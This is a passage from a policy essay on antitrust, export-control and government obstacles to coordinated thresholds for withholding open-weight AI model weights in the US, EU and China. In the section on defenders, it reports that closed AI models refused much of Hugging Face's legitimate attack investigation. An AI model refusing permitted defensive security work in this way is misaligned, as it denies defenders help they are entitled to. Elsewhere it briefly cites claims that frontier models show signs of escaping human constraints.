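AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would grant these companies an exemption. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both regulation and an exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of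 AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, also see the request as a ruse.

Antitrust specialists are less hostile to cooperation, but most dislike exemptions too. For *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked a panel of experts how the law should treat competitors that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance from the agencies. One thought a standards body could handle safety within existing law. Another doubted that courts could weigh safety against competition, and cited the engineers' case. The Chamber gives no names or numbers, so its panel is only a rough guide to expert opinion.

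### Protection without a new law

The Justice Department and the FTC could start by explaining how they would judge a safety agreement. They issued guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000 but withdrew them in December 2024 without a replacement. In 2026 they opened a joint inquiry into new guidelines, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked the agencies to cover AI safety in them. The agencies were still working on the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and do not appear to have published them since.

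Restoring the old guidelines would not be enough. They included "safety zones" for collaborations that the agencies would normally not challenge, such as those whose participants together had no more than 20% of the market. A release threshold works only if nearly all the leading open-weight developers join, so an agreement on one would fall far outside that zone. New guidelines would have to state when the rule of reason applies to safety thresholds.

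Developers can also describe a planned agreement to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter. The department may say that it does not intend to sue, say that it will, or decline to state its intentions. ProMarket recommends this procedure as a check on AI companies that cooperate on security. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing options leave more room for safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. The department can choose to answer quickly. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, it and the FTC promised to answer related requests within a week.

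A favourable letter states only what the department intends at the time, and it does not bind private plaintiffs. But it would give the developers some evidence of good faith, and they would have to define their rule precisely to write the request. Felstead suggests that laboratories may have avoided asking because a refusal to answer would leave them more worried.

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act offers stronger protection. It lets the President or a delegated official arrange voluntary agreements between companies to help provide for national defence. Companies that follow an approved agreement have a defence against antitrust claims, including private ones. The Attorney General must first find that no agreement less harmful to competition would serve the purpose. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 so that companies could coordinate supplies of medical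 equipment.

It could protect an agreement among Amazon, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. An agreement that included Chinese developers such as DeepSeek or Alibaba would do the most good, but the government seems very unlikely to use a national defence law to approve one, particularly since Alibaba is on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

### The bill in Congress

The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced in July, would let companies share information about serious AI risks and agree to delay or limit a model's release. Before limiting a release, they would have to tell the Justice Department in writing which risk they had found and what they planned to restrict. They would not need the department's approval, and the notice would stay secret.

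The risks covered include models that would substantially help someone develop a chemical, biological or offensive cyber weapon, so an agreement on a hacking threshold would be covered. But the companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing the risk, and that no more than an insubstantial part of the action served other purposes. A developer that withheld a model's weights and then earned more from its API might struggle to prove this. The Attorney General could also ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase the overall risk.

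The sponsors' main concern is China. *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026) presents the bill as a way for American developers to resist Chinese distillation, and notes that companies sharing information about cyber threats already have similar protection. Schnabel and Crane (2026) support the bill in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. The bill's text does not clearly exclude private Chinese companies from an agreement, but the risks it lists include AI that China or a company it controls develops in a threatening way. American lawyers would therefore hesitate to use the bill for a pact with Chinese developers.

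The House version of the bill has five Republican and four Democratic co-sponsors (AIP, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026*, 2026). Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. Neither measure appears to have become law by early December.

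Congress could avoid most of these difficulties by requiring developers to withhold the weights of models above a set limit, because a company that obeys such a law is not conspiring with its competitors.

### Europe's exemption for useful agreements

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements that restrict competition, including by limiting production or technical development. It can apply to American and Chinese companies if their agreement affects the European market, and the European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal standard.

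But Article 101 also contains an exemption that allows a broader defence than American courts accept. An agreement qualifies if it meets four conditions:

- It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
- Consumers receive a fair share of the benefit.
- It restricts the companies no more than necessary.
- It leaves substantial competition in the market.

The nearest precedent is an agreement by washing machine manufacturers, who together had more than 90% of European sales, to stop making or importing the least energy-efficient models. In a decision published in 2000, the European Commission found that the agreement restricted competition but exempted it. Buyers would save on electricity, and the Commission estimated the benefits to society at more than seven times the extra cost of the better machines.

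Developers could argue that they too were withdrawing a dangerous category of product while competing on everything else. Many businesses that use AI models would also benefit from fewer cyberattacks, which should help satisfy the condition about consumers. But the Commission could calculate how much electricity an efficient washing machine saves, whereas nobody can yet calculate how many attacks withholding a model would prevent. The developers would also have to show that a short delay or a weaker model would not be enough. A rule that let them choose between withholding the weights and removing the dangerous capability would therefore be easier to defend.

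In its 2023 guidelines, the Commission looks favourably on standards that any competitor can help write and no company has to follow. Companies with a novel question can ask it for informal guidance. A shared threshold is therefore more likely to be allowed in Europe than in the United States, but if someone challenged it, the developers would have to prove that they met all four conditions.

### China's Anti-Monopoly Law

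Article 17 of China's Anti-Monopoly Law, as amended in 2022, forbids competitors from agreeing to limit output or to restrict the development of new technology and products. The State Administration for Market Regulation can fine a company that carries out such an agreement between 1% and 10% of its previous year's sales. The law also covers agreements made abroad if they restrict competition in China, so it could apply to an agreement between Moonshot and Meta wherever they signed it.

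Article 20 exempts some agreements, including those that unify product standards and those that serve public interests such as energy conservation or disaster relief. AI safety is not among the examples, but it could plausibly count as a public interest. To use either exemption, the companies must also show that the agreement would not severely restrict competition and that consumers would share the benefits. A narrow limit on hacking ability would be easier to justify than a general promise to publish fewer models.

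The law also forbids trade associations from organising anticompetitive agreements. This matters for the AI Industry Alliance, through which Chinese developers could agree on a threshold. The backing of the ministry behind the Alliance would probably make enforcement less likely, but the ministry could not set the law aside, because the law also forbids officials from abusing their powers to force companies into such agreements. The Alliance would be safer if it published a technical standard under one of the exemptions and let each company adopt it on its own.

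### What happened to the Chinese vitamin C makers

If American plaintiffs sued a Chinese developer, the developer might argue that its government had required it to cooperate. Chinese vitamin C manufacturers won with this defence, but it took them sixteen years.

In 2005 American buyers accused Chinese vitamin C manufacturers of fixing export prices since late 2001, when Chinese companies supplied about 60% of the world's vitamin C. The manufacturers admitted coordinating their prices but said that Chinese law required it. China's Ministry of Commerce said the same in a brief to the federal court in New York. The judge was not convinced, and in 2013 a jury found against the two remaining defendants. The damages came to about $147 million after tripling.

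An appeals court threw out the verdict in 2016 because it thought American judges had to accept the ministry's reasonable explanation of Chinese law. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in 2018, holding in *Animal Science Products v. Hebei Welcome* that judges should give a foreign government's account respectful consideration but may weigh it against other evidence. That evidence included China's statement to the World Trade Organization that it had stopped controlling vitamin C exports in 2002.

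The appeals court then examined the Chinese rules for itself and decided in 2021, by two votes to one, that they had required the manufacturers to fix prices. The companies could not have obeyed both countries' laws, so the court ordered the case dismissed out of respect for China's authority over its own exporters.

DeepSeek could not use this defence for a policy it had adopted voluntarily, and the Alliance's commitments are voluntary too. Informal pressure from a ministry might lead to the same long dispute about what the government had required. A published order with penalties would be much better evidence of a requirement.

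Such an order would not protect American companies in the same agreement, because Chinese law would not have required them to join. If a court dismissed the claims against DeepSeek and Alibaba but allowed those against Meta and OpenAI, the two American companies could have to pay for all the harm the agreement caused.

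## Would Beijing let Chinese firms hold back?

Beijing does not appear to have published an order to withhold weights, although one would help a Chinese developer defend itself in an American court. It also does not appear to require anyone to publish weights. Alibaba kept Qwen3-Max closed in 2025 and suffered no known penalty. The government has encouraged open releases while expanding its means of controlling them, so a company that wants to promise to withhold weights has to guess how officials will weigh openness against control.

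### The official case for openness

In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published AI Plus, a plan to spread AI through the economy. It set targets for smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The State Council also promised to support open-source communities, make more models, tools and datasets openly available, and develop open-source projects with international influence. It encouraged universities to give students credit for open-source work. None of these measures requires developers to release their models, so they can keep their weights private without breaking any rule.

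The current five-year plan, for 2026 to 2030, builds on AI Plus. In its recommendations for the plan, the Communist Party's Central Committee called on the country to apply AI across industry, culture, welfare and government. It also asked for better laws, policies and ethical rules on AI.

Xi Jinping made a similar pairing at the opening of the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, quotes his line that China must "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy, disagrees with some observers who took this as a commitment to open weights whatever the risk. Xi listed four views on AI. The first was openness and shared benefit, and the second was risk awareness and keeping AI secure and controllable. He closed by asking for better measures against loss of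 control. The phrase "open source and openness" also goes back to a 2017 government plan, before large language models became popular, so it covers more than publishing weights.

### What China and its companies gain

Open releases have put Chinese technology into products around the world. Webster thinks this may win China some goodwill and send customers to its cloud companies, and that cheap open-weight models undercut the American companies ahead of them. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, expected wide adoption to change whose technology other countries rely on.

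Openness also helps China cope with American limits on chip exports. Practitioners quoted in Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* put Huawei's AI chips roughly two generations behind the leading international ones. Chinese laboratories still train their best models largely on foreign chips accessed through partners abroad. When computing power is this scarce, a laboratory that publishes a good model spares others from having to train their own.

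Beijing also wants developing countries to see it as a partner. The commerce ministry has promised easier technology exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025. Open weights help because no foreign company can withdraw them.

A strong open release brings a company attention, investors and staff, though Webster is less sure that it brings revenue. Releasing the weights also lets cloud companies elsewhere supply the computing power to run the model, which matters to a developer that can barely serve its users while training the next version. An American company that withholds weights can sell access from its own data centres, but a Chinese company can do so only as far as its chips allow, so it would probably lose more foreign users under the same release threshold.

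China could keep most of these benefits if its companies withheld only a few very dangerous models, though it would lose some of its reputation for sharing its best work. In August, Webster contrasted China with American companies that kept even their older models closed. That contrast has weakened since Meta and Amazon published strong models, and their competition gives Chinese developers another reason to keep publishing.

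### Rules for services, and a warning about open models

China's main rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in China. They require the state to put equal emphasis on development and security. A company whose chatbot could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. The rules do not apply to a developer that offers no service to the Chinese public, so they give officials much more control over chatbots offered in China than over model weights downloaded abroad.

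The national cybersecurity standards committee addressed open models more directly in version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, released in September 2025. It warned that faults in an open-source model can spread to everything built on it, and that criminals can use such models to train malicious ones. It also listed the loss of control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons as a risk. But the framework is guidance rather than law, and it sets no capability level above which developers should keep weights private.

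The committee's method for grading risk also works poorly for open weights. The grade depends on how capable a system is, where people use it and how widely. A developer can estimate all three for its own service, but before it publishes weights it can measure only capability.

### Does publishing weights count as an export?

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, including 23 in AI, to the country's list of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. They took public comments until 15 November and do not appear to have published a final version of the revised list by early December.

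Two of the additions concern hacking. One would ban companies from exporting technology that uses AI to generate and vary malicious code, and the other would require a licence to export technology that uses AI to find software flaws. In 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a commerce ministry spokesperson warned that national security and humanity would be in danger if non-state or malicious groups obtained the malware technology, which is much the same reason developers give for withholding weights.

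Other additions are meant to protect China's secrets. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) mentions a ban on exporting the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data. Beijing could therefore want to keep a model's weights at home even if the model wouldn't help attackers.

Publishing weights counts as an export if the model contains a listed technology. The ministry's test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country, and the spokesperson included open-sourcing among the exports that would receive an automatic licence. MiniMax understood the rules the same way. It told the Hong Kong stock exchange that it had completed the registration needed to open-source several recent and forthcoming models, according to 第一财经's *MINIMAX：完成若干近期已发布及预期将发布的模型的开源及海外授权使用所需的商务部技术出口登记手续* (2026).

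| What a Chinese developer does | Treatment in the October draft |
|---|---|
| Sells access through an API, website or app | Outside the controls |
| Publishes restricted AI technology as open source | An export with an automatic licence |
| Shares technology that is already public | Outside the controls |
| Installs a restricted model on servers abroad | An export; an automatic licence may be available if the developer uses its own cloud |
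| Sells a foreign buyer technology for finding software flaws with AI | An export that needs a licence |
| Exports technology for generating malware with AI | Banned |

Beijing could slow open releases considerably, without passing a new law, by moving them from automatic to ordinary licensing. Under automatic licensing, a developer could publish almost as soon as it applied. Under the ordinary procedure, officials have up to 30 working days just to decide whether to approve an export in principle.

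The controls are less clear about general-purpose models that can write malware. If the ministries decided that such a model contained the banned technology, an automatic licence would presumably not be available, and they could block most strong programming models. They would block very few if they had only specialised tools in mind. The spokesperson said that products made with a listed technology fall outside the controls, which supports the narrower reading. But model weights are both a finished product and a technology that others can build on, so a company could not be certain which reading would apply.

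The controls would also loosen over time. The ministry plans to leave out technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and to remove technologies from the list once they are no longer advanced. This resembles DeepSeek's relative tiers and has the same weakness, because a hacking skill can still do harm after it is no longer advanced.

Until the final list takes effect, companies must register before they export any of the proposed technologies, and they decide for themselves whether a model contains one. The spokesperson described registration as a way for the ministry to learn about demand and guard against risk, and did not mention approval. But registration still gives officials advance notice of a release, so they could ask the company to wait.

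### Stronger official language in November

On 3 November 2026 China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, ifeng reported. Those standards could include conditions for publishing weights, since release is part of the life cycle, but the agency does not appear to have proposed any such conditions.

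The same month, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It also said that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in a post on the forum LessWrong, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay doesn't bind companies, but it makes it safer for officials and executives to argue that some models are too dangerous to publish.

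### Will Beijing restrict the strongest open models?

In July 2026 it looked quite possible that Beijing would restrict open weights. The commerce ministry had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign downloads of their weights while still letting foreigners use the models as services, according to OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*. Part of the aim was to stop Western companies from acquiring Chinese technology and start-ups. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* cautioned that officials had not decided anything and that their options ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China.

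Mark Witzke, a researcher at the University of California San Diego, told Shen (2026) that as open-weight models approached the hacking and biological risks of Anthropic's Mythos, China might find them too dangerous to release.

The draft that followed in October was close to the mildest option. DeepSeek and MiniMax registered within six days, according to an account linked to the state broadcaster and cited in ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). The weights of GLM-5.3 went public around the same time, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November. Alibaba's open release in December is weaker evidence of official tolerance, because that model was much smaller.

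The new procedure may even encourage some companies to publish. One start-up founder told 财联社 (*DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心*, 2026) that smaller firms had been cautious abroad because they could not tell where the legal limits were. Those firms can now follow the examples of DeepSeek and MiniMax, which have completed the registration.

So the general clampdown that some expected did not come in the autumn. Witzke's forecast is harder to judge, because it concerned models as dangerous as Mythos. Kimi K3 was well behind the leading American models at hacking in July, and Moonshot deliberately weakened K3's successor. Quite possibly, no Chinese company has yet tried to publish such a dangerous model. The October releases are also a weak test of the proposed malware ban, which was not yet in force.

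### Or will it leave restraint to the companies?

In July, the heads of Chinese laboratories told visitors from Asia Society that the government was not pressing them to close their models. If that was true and remained true, the steps that Moonshot, Tencent, Alibaba and DeepSeek took between October and December were the companies' own decisions. But executives have a reason to play down official pressure when speaking to foreigners, and Asia Society was less confident than the laboratories that the consensus on open weights would last.

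Another possible explanation is that Moonshot cut hacking data because it expected an export ban. It announced the cuts eight days after the ministries proposed to ban exports of AI malware technology. It must have filtered the data before it trained the model, so it can hardly have been reacting to the published draft. But the ministry says it consulted major companies beforehand, and Moonshot could have heard about the proposal then. It could equally have been responding to the British and American tests of Kimi K3, or to customers worried about hacking. The companies' actions don't show which explanation is right.

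A company that withholds weights for its own reasons can promise to keep doing so under a shared release threshold, but one that is only following official hints may stop withholding them when the hints end.

### Or has it not decided?

Webster said in August that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance openness and control. He had no doubt that it could stop a release, so he inferred that officials had not considered DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk.

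Cyberattacks on Chinese interests seem to him more likely to change their minds than the prospect of dissidents using open-weight models to organise against the Party, which he doubts they fear. The strongest models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity, and anyone who used one to reach a large Chinese audience would still have to get past identity checks and surveillance. But Chinese power companies and banks are as exposed as foreign ones to an attacker with a downloaded model, so officials would have a domestic reason to support a threshold for hacking.

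Webster's view best fits what happened in the autumn, although it was easier to satisfy than the other forecasts because almost anything short of a final rule would have fit it. The October draft also leaves less undecided. Under it, Beijing would treat the open release of listed technology as an export, expect advance notice, and allow the release by default. Beijing has not said how capable a model would have to be before it stopped allowing release by default.

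This leaves the companies some room to set their own threshold for withholding weights based on a model's hacking ability. Such a threshold would address a concern the ministry has already expressed and would not contradict any published policy. It would also spare officials from having to choose one, though they might still prefer to choose it themselves, particularly if the alternative was a threshold negotiated with American companies.

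### What could a Chinese company promise foreigners?

A Chinese developer does not appear to need permission to promise to keep certain weights private. Export rules restrict what leaves the country, so they don't prevent a company from withholding weights. Z.ai, MiniMax and 01.AI all signed the Seoul commitments, and none is known to have been penalized in China for doing so. The arrangements that would make such a promise credible raise harder legal questions.

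Outside testing is the most important of these. Foreign testers can use a model through its API, because the ministry would not control API access. Sending them unpublished weights to retrain would probably be an export, and the automatic licence for open-sourcing would not cover a private transfer. The ministry has also offered automatic licences for joint research that uses foreign resources and for work on international standards, so a developer might be able to present the test as either.

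A test that retrains a model to hack is particularly awkward because it would improve the skills that the ministries want to control, and the testers might then hold a technology that no company may export. It would be simpler for an organisation in China, such as Concordia AI, to retrain the model on Chinese servers and send only the scores to its foreign partners. Those partners would have to trust its work or be allowed to watch.

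China's Data Security Law creates a separate obstacle. Under Article 36, companies need official approval before they give data stored in China to a foreign judicial or law enforcement body. The European Commission can demand information under the AI Act, and a Chinese developer might argue that it could not answer without Beijing's consent. The developer would have a stronger case if it had asked for that consent before signing any agreement.

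China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 forbids anyone to help carry out a foreign government's discriminatory measures against Chinese organisations. A threshold for withholding weights that restrained Meta and DeepSeek equally should not fall under that law. But if a Chinese company made a promise in order to get off an American blacklist, an official who disliked the promise might decide that the law applied.

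A large Chinese developer would probably consult officials before joining any agreement with American rivals, whether or not the law required it. Such companies depend on the government for licences, and the ministry was already discussing foreign downloads with several of them in July. American partners could ask for evidence that officials did not object, such as a public statement from the AI Industry Alliance. Without such evidence, they would have to allow for a ministry later telling the company to withdraw from testing or stop sharing results.

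### DeepSeek's missing document

On 3 December DeepSeek, a leading Chinese company, published a policy saying when it would withhold weights. The policy was removed a day later, possibly because officials objected.

The authorities might have had reasons to ask DeepSeek to remove the text. DeepSeek announced red lines for publishing weights while the ministries were still working on their own controls, and some readers took the announcement as a retreat from open source, which Xi had praised in July. But a state-backed institute, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, helped write those red lines, and the ministry shares DeepSeek's concern about cyberattacks. 观察者网 also reported the removal and described the missing text in detail. That would be surprising if the authorities had wanted to suppress the whole subject, though they could still have made a quiet request to DeepSeek.

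The removal alone reveals little, because the answer depends on how often officials object to such documents. Suppose they object to one in ten and always get it taken down within a day, and that companies take down one in twenty of the rest for their own reasons. The chance that officials were behind a given removal would then be:

0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05) ≈ 69%

If officials objected to only one document in fifty, the chance would be about 29%. Nobody outside the government has good figures for either rate. The removal should make official pressure seem more likely than before, but it cannot show that pressure was the cause.

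Even proof that officials made the request would not show why they made it. They might have rejected the idea of withholding weights, accepted it but disliked a private company announcing it first, or wanted DeepSeek to wait for the final export list. If they rejected the idea, a shared release threshold would be much harder to negotiate, but if they wanted DeepSeek to wait, it would only be delayed.

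DeepSeek's next open-weight release should provide better evidence. If DeepSeek confirms in the model card that it assessed the model under the policy, as it promised, the policy is still in use, regardless of who had the document taken down. If the card omits this, DeepSeek has at least stopped making the commitment in public, and other developers would be unwise to rely on it.

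## Do Washington and Brussels want their developers to hold back?

Neither the US government nor the European Union is urging its developers to publish fewer weights. Both want more domestic open models so that their companies don't have to build on foreign ones. EU law requires the provider of a very capable model to judge whether the model's risks are acceptable. No US federal law requires this, and the White House has left open-weight models out of its review of dangerous capabilities.

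### What the White House promised open models

The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), published that July, is the Trump administration's main statement of support for open weights. The administration argued that start-ups can build on open models without depending on one supplier, and that businesses and agencies can use them without sending sensitive data to anyone. It also saw "geostrategic value" in open models because companies and researchers worldwide might adopt them as standards, and it wanted those standards to be American. Semafor's *Trump’s AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) called this support unexpected because some officials worried that China was benefiting from shared American knowledge.

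The administration let each developer decide whether to publish weights and named no level of danger at which developers should withhold them. Its practical measures were modest. According to the Open Source Initiative's *White House releases AI Action Plan, includes Open Source*, it asked the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, to hold meetings on how smaller businesses could adopt open models. It also recommended giving academics and start-ups more access to computing power.

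After studying open weights for the Biden administration, NTIA concluded in July 2024 that the evidence of marginal risk did not yet justify restrictions. It advised the government to monitor the risk and be ready to act. This advice came somewhat closer to a release threshold than anything in the Action Plan, but NTIA did not say how much risk would justify restrictions.

### What federal agencies did next

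On 7 August 2026 the Energy Department launched the Genesis Open Models Initiative. It plans to work with companies, national laboratories and universities to develop a family of open-weight models for scientific research, as DeepTech深科技's *美国AI4S战略进入实施阶段，能源部牵头打造“创世纪”开放科学大模型* (2026) reported. A model that is good at chemistry and biology could also help someone make a weapon, so the department, like Meta or DeepSeek, will have to decide how capable a model it is willing to release.

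That summer, the White House designed a review of models with dangerous hacking skills. An executive order of June 2026 had allowed the government to get access to certain models in the 30 days before their release. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported, citing three people familiar with the plan, that the review would cover leading closed models, such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's, but not open-weight ones. Companies take part voluntarily. The White House also wrote into the framework that nothing in it restricts open models after their release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

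Exempting open-weight models from government testing is backwards if the aim is to catch irreversible mistakes. One possible defence is that these models were less capable than the best closed ones, so the government was using its limited testing time where new dangers appear first. That defence weakens as the gap narrows. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reported that officials might review open-weight models later if their capabilities jumped, which would amount to an unstated threshold for testing.

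Later that month the White House published a national security technology strategy that named 15 critical areas, including AI. Stan (2026), in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*, found no mention of open weights in the strategy's 24 pages. This omission is weak evidence that the White House had changed its position, since it called its lists incomplete and a separate AI plan was still due.

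Support in Congress has been more explicit. On 1 September a House subcommittee passed the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which would have the Commerce Department identify and help remove barriers to the use of American open models. The department would also publish assessments of leading models from adversary countries, covering their safeguards against misuse and their usefulness for making weapons, according to the Office of Rep. Gabe Evans' *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026). Those assessments could supply evidence for a shared release threshold, but the bill defines the American models it promotes separately, so they would not automatically face the same test.

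### Would American restraint hand developers to China?

The usual objection to American restraint is that developers who cannot get strong American weights will build on Chinese ones. They will then write software around those models, train their own versions and become reluctant to switch. If so, restraint would weaken American influence without reducing the number of dangerous models in circulation.

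Chinese models are popular. *The Open-Weight Advantage* quotes Clément Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, as saying that they accounted for 41% of downloads there over the past year, more than American models. In March 2026, *Two Loops*, a paper from the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, counted more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen, the largest such family on Hugging Face. On OpenRouter, as noted earlier, Chinese open-weight models took seven of the top ten places in August.

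None of these figures measures a share of the whole AI market. One company may download a model thousands of times automatically, while another downloads it once and serves millions of customers. OpenRouter attracts developers who shop around and misses most people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly. The House Committee on Homeland Security and its partner committee found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy, but that much of this use was hard to track.

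A narrow release threshold would also affect far fewer users than the download figures suggest. Many of the most popular Qwen models are small enough to run on a laptop, and no plausible limit on hacking ability would cover them. Only the flagships would be at risk of being withheld, and a developer could still publish a weakened version, as Moonshot did. A business that wants to summarise customer records would hardly notice the difference.

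Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) makes a stronger case that withholding weights would hurt defenders. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company first asked closed models to help investigate. They refused much of the work because their safeguards treated analysing an attack like launching one. Hugging Face turned instead to a version of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 that Nvidia had adapted. This shows that overcautious filters can hinder defenders, but closed developers could also fix the problem by giving trusted security teams a less restricted service. Hall quotes Cambridge researcher Hanna Foerster as saying that some providers do this for defensive work, but that academics who study attacks find such access much harder to get.

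The objection is strongest against a rule that binds only American developers. If Moonshot and Alibaba kept to the same limit, a developer who wanted a model above it could not download a Chinese one instead.

### Three ideas for American open models

*An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026), published in October by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposes a bargain with American laboratories. The laboratories want antitrust protection so that they can cooperate on security. Those that use it would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model passed an independent risk evaluation. The paper argues that the schedule should be predictable because developers cannot plan a product around occasional American releases. Regular releases would also let many cloud companies offer the same model, which would push its price towards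 the cost of running it.

The evaluation would give the United States a working release threshold, and an outsider would decide whether a model passed. If the evaluators used the test and limit that Concordia AI used for Chinese models, the two countries would share a threshold without signing an agreement. But a laboratory that had to release a model to the public by a certain date would want an easy test, and so would officials who had promised voters a rival to Qwen. The bargain would be safer if a laboratory could meet its obligation with an older or weaker model whenever its latest one failed.

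Hedlin would rather have the government promise developers a fixed reward, from a fund of tens of billions of dollars, for any American open-weight model that met set standards of performance and safety. The government would pay only on delivery and take no shares in the companies. Agencies that need to run models on their own servers would also favor secure American open-weight models.

Rewards are a promising way to make a threshold easier for developers to accept, because they could replace some of the income lost by removing a dangerous skill or delaying a release. Hedlin also suggests that the United States share methods for making open models safer with China, much as it once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. Sharing methods would help most with removing capabilities, since Moonshot's first attempt left most of the hacking skill in place.

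His plan would also have closed laboratories sell American open-weight developers the right to distil their models. This would probably bring American open models closer to the best closed ones and leave defenders less time to prepare, which could make a threshold more urgent. A licence could exclude hacking and biology, though those skills are hard to separate from ordinary programming and science.

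In *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Williams (2026) argues that the United States bet on leading through frontier models and may be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. If price draws users to Chinese models, the United States could compete with cheap open models that stay well below any danger limit, and a shared threshold would do little to weaken its position. The threshold would do more harm if users chose Chinese models for their peak performance, because that is what it would limit.

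### The autumn attacks

Worries about open models grew after a series of cyberattacks in the autumn of 2026. Over a few days in late September and early October, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports that the House committees cited in November, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, with some attackers using cheap open models and others using illicitly resold access to commercial ones (CyberScoop, November 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*).

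These attacks are a good reason to take open-weight models seriously, but they don't clearly support a threshold at the frontier. DeepSeek's V4 Pro was worse at hacking than the best open-weight models in Concordia AI's tests, so such a threshold would probably have let DeepSeek publish the sort of model that the attacker used. The British agency also said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

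The committees' more worrying evidence is about GLM 5.3. In September an American frontier developer reported that the model could build complete attacks by itself about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. If that is right, anyone can already download the weights of a model with some of the skills that led Anthropic to hold back Mythos. The developer had a commercial interest in the comparison, and Epoch AI put GLM 5.3 slightly further behind, at six to seven months. The committees also say that anyone can remove the model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

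### Restricting Chinese models or restricting weights

Washington has so far thought more about keeping Chinese models out than about keeping any weights private. In 2025, officials considered putting Chinese laboratories on the Entity List and making American companies that hosted Chinese models liable for security breaches. Colleagues who feared stifling innovation blocked these ideas, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026).

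Kimi K3 revived the argument in July 2026. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that the administration defended open weights but accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions. Officials also discussed barring American cloud companies from doing business with Chinese makers of open models. After protests from Silicon Valley, they decided to focus on making American models more competitive, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which cites the New York Times.

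Companies took sides according to their interests. OpenAI and Anthropic pressed for limits on Chinese rivals, while executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta feared that the two companies would use the issue to protect their market position. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, thought the fight was mostly about money, with security added on. OpenAI later joined Google DeepMind in signing a letter against regulating open-weight models, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions on Chinese open-weight models*. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models because they lower costs across industry, according to Dille (2026), *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*.

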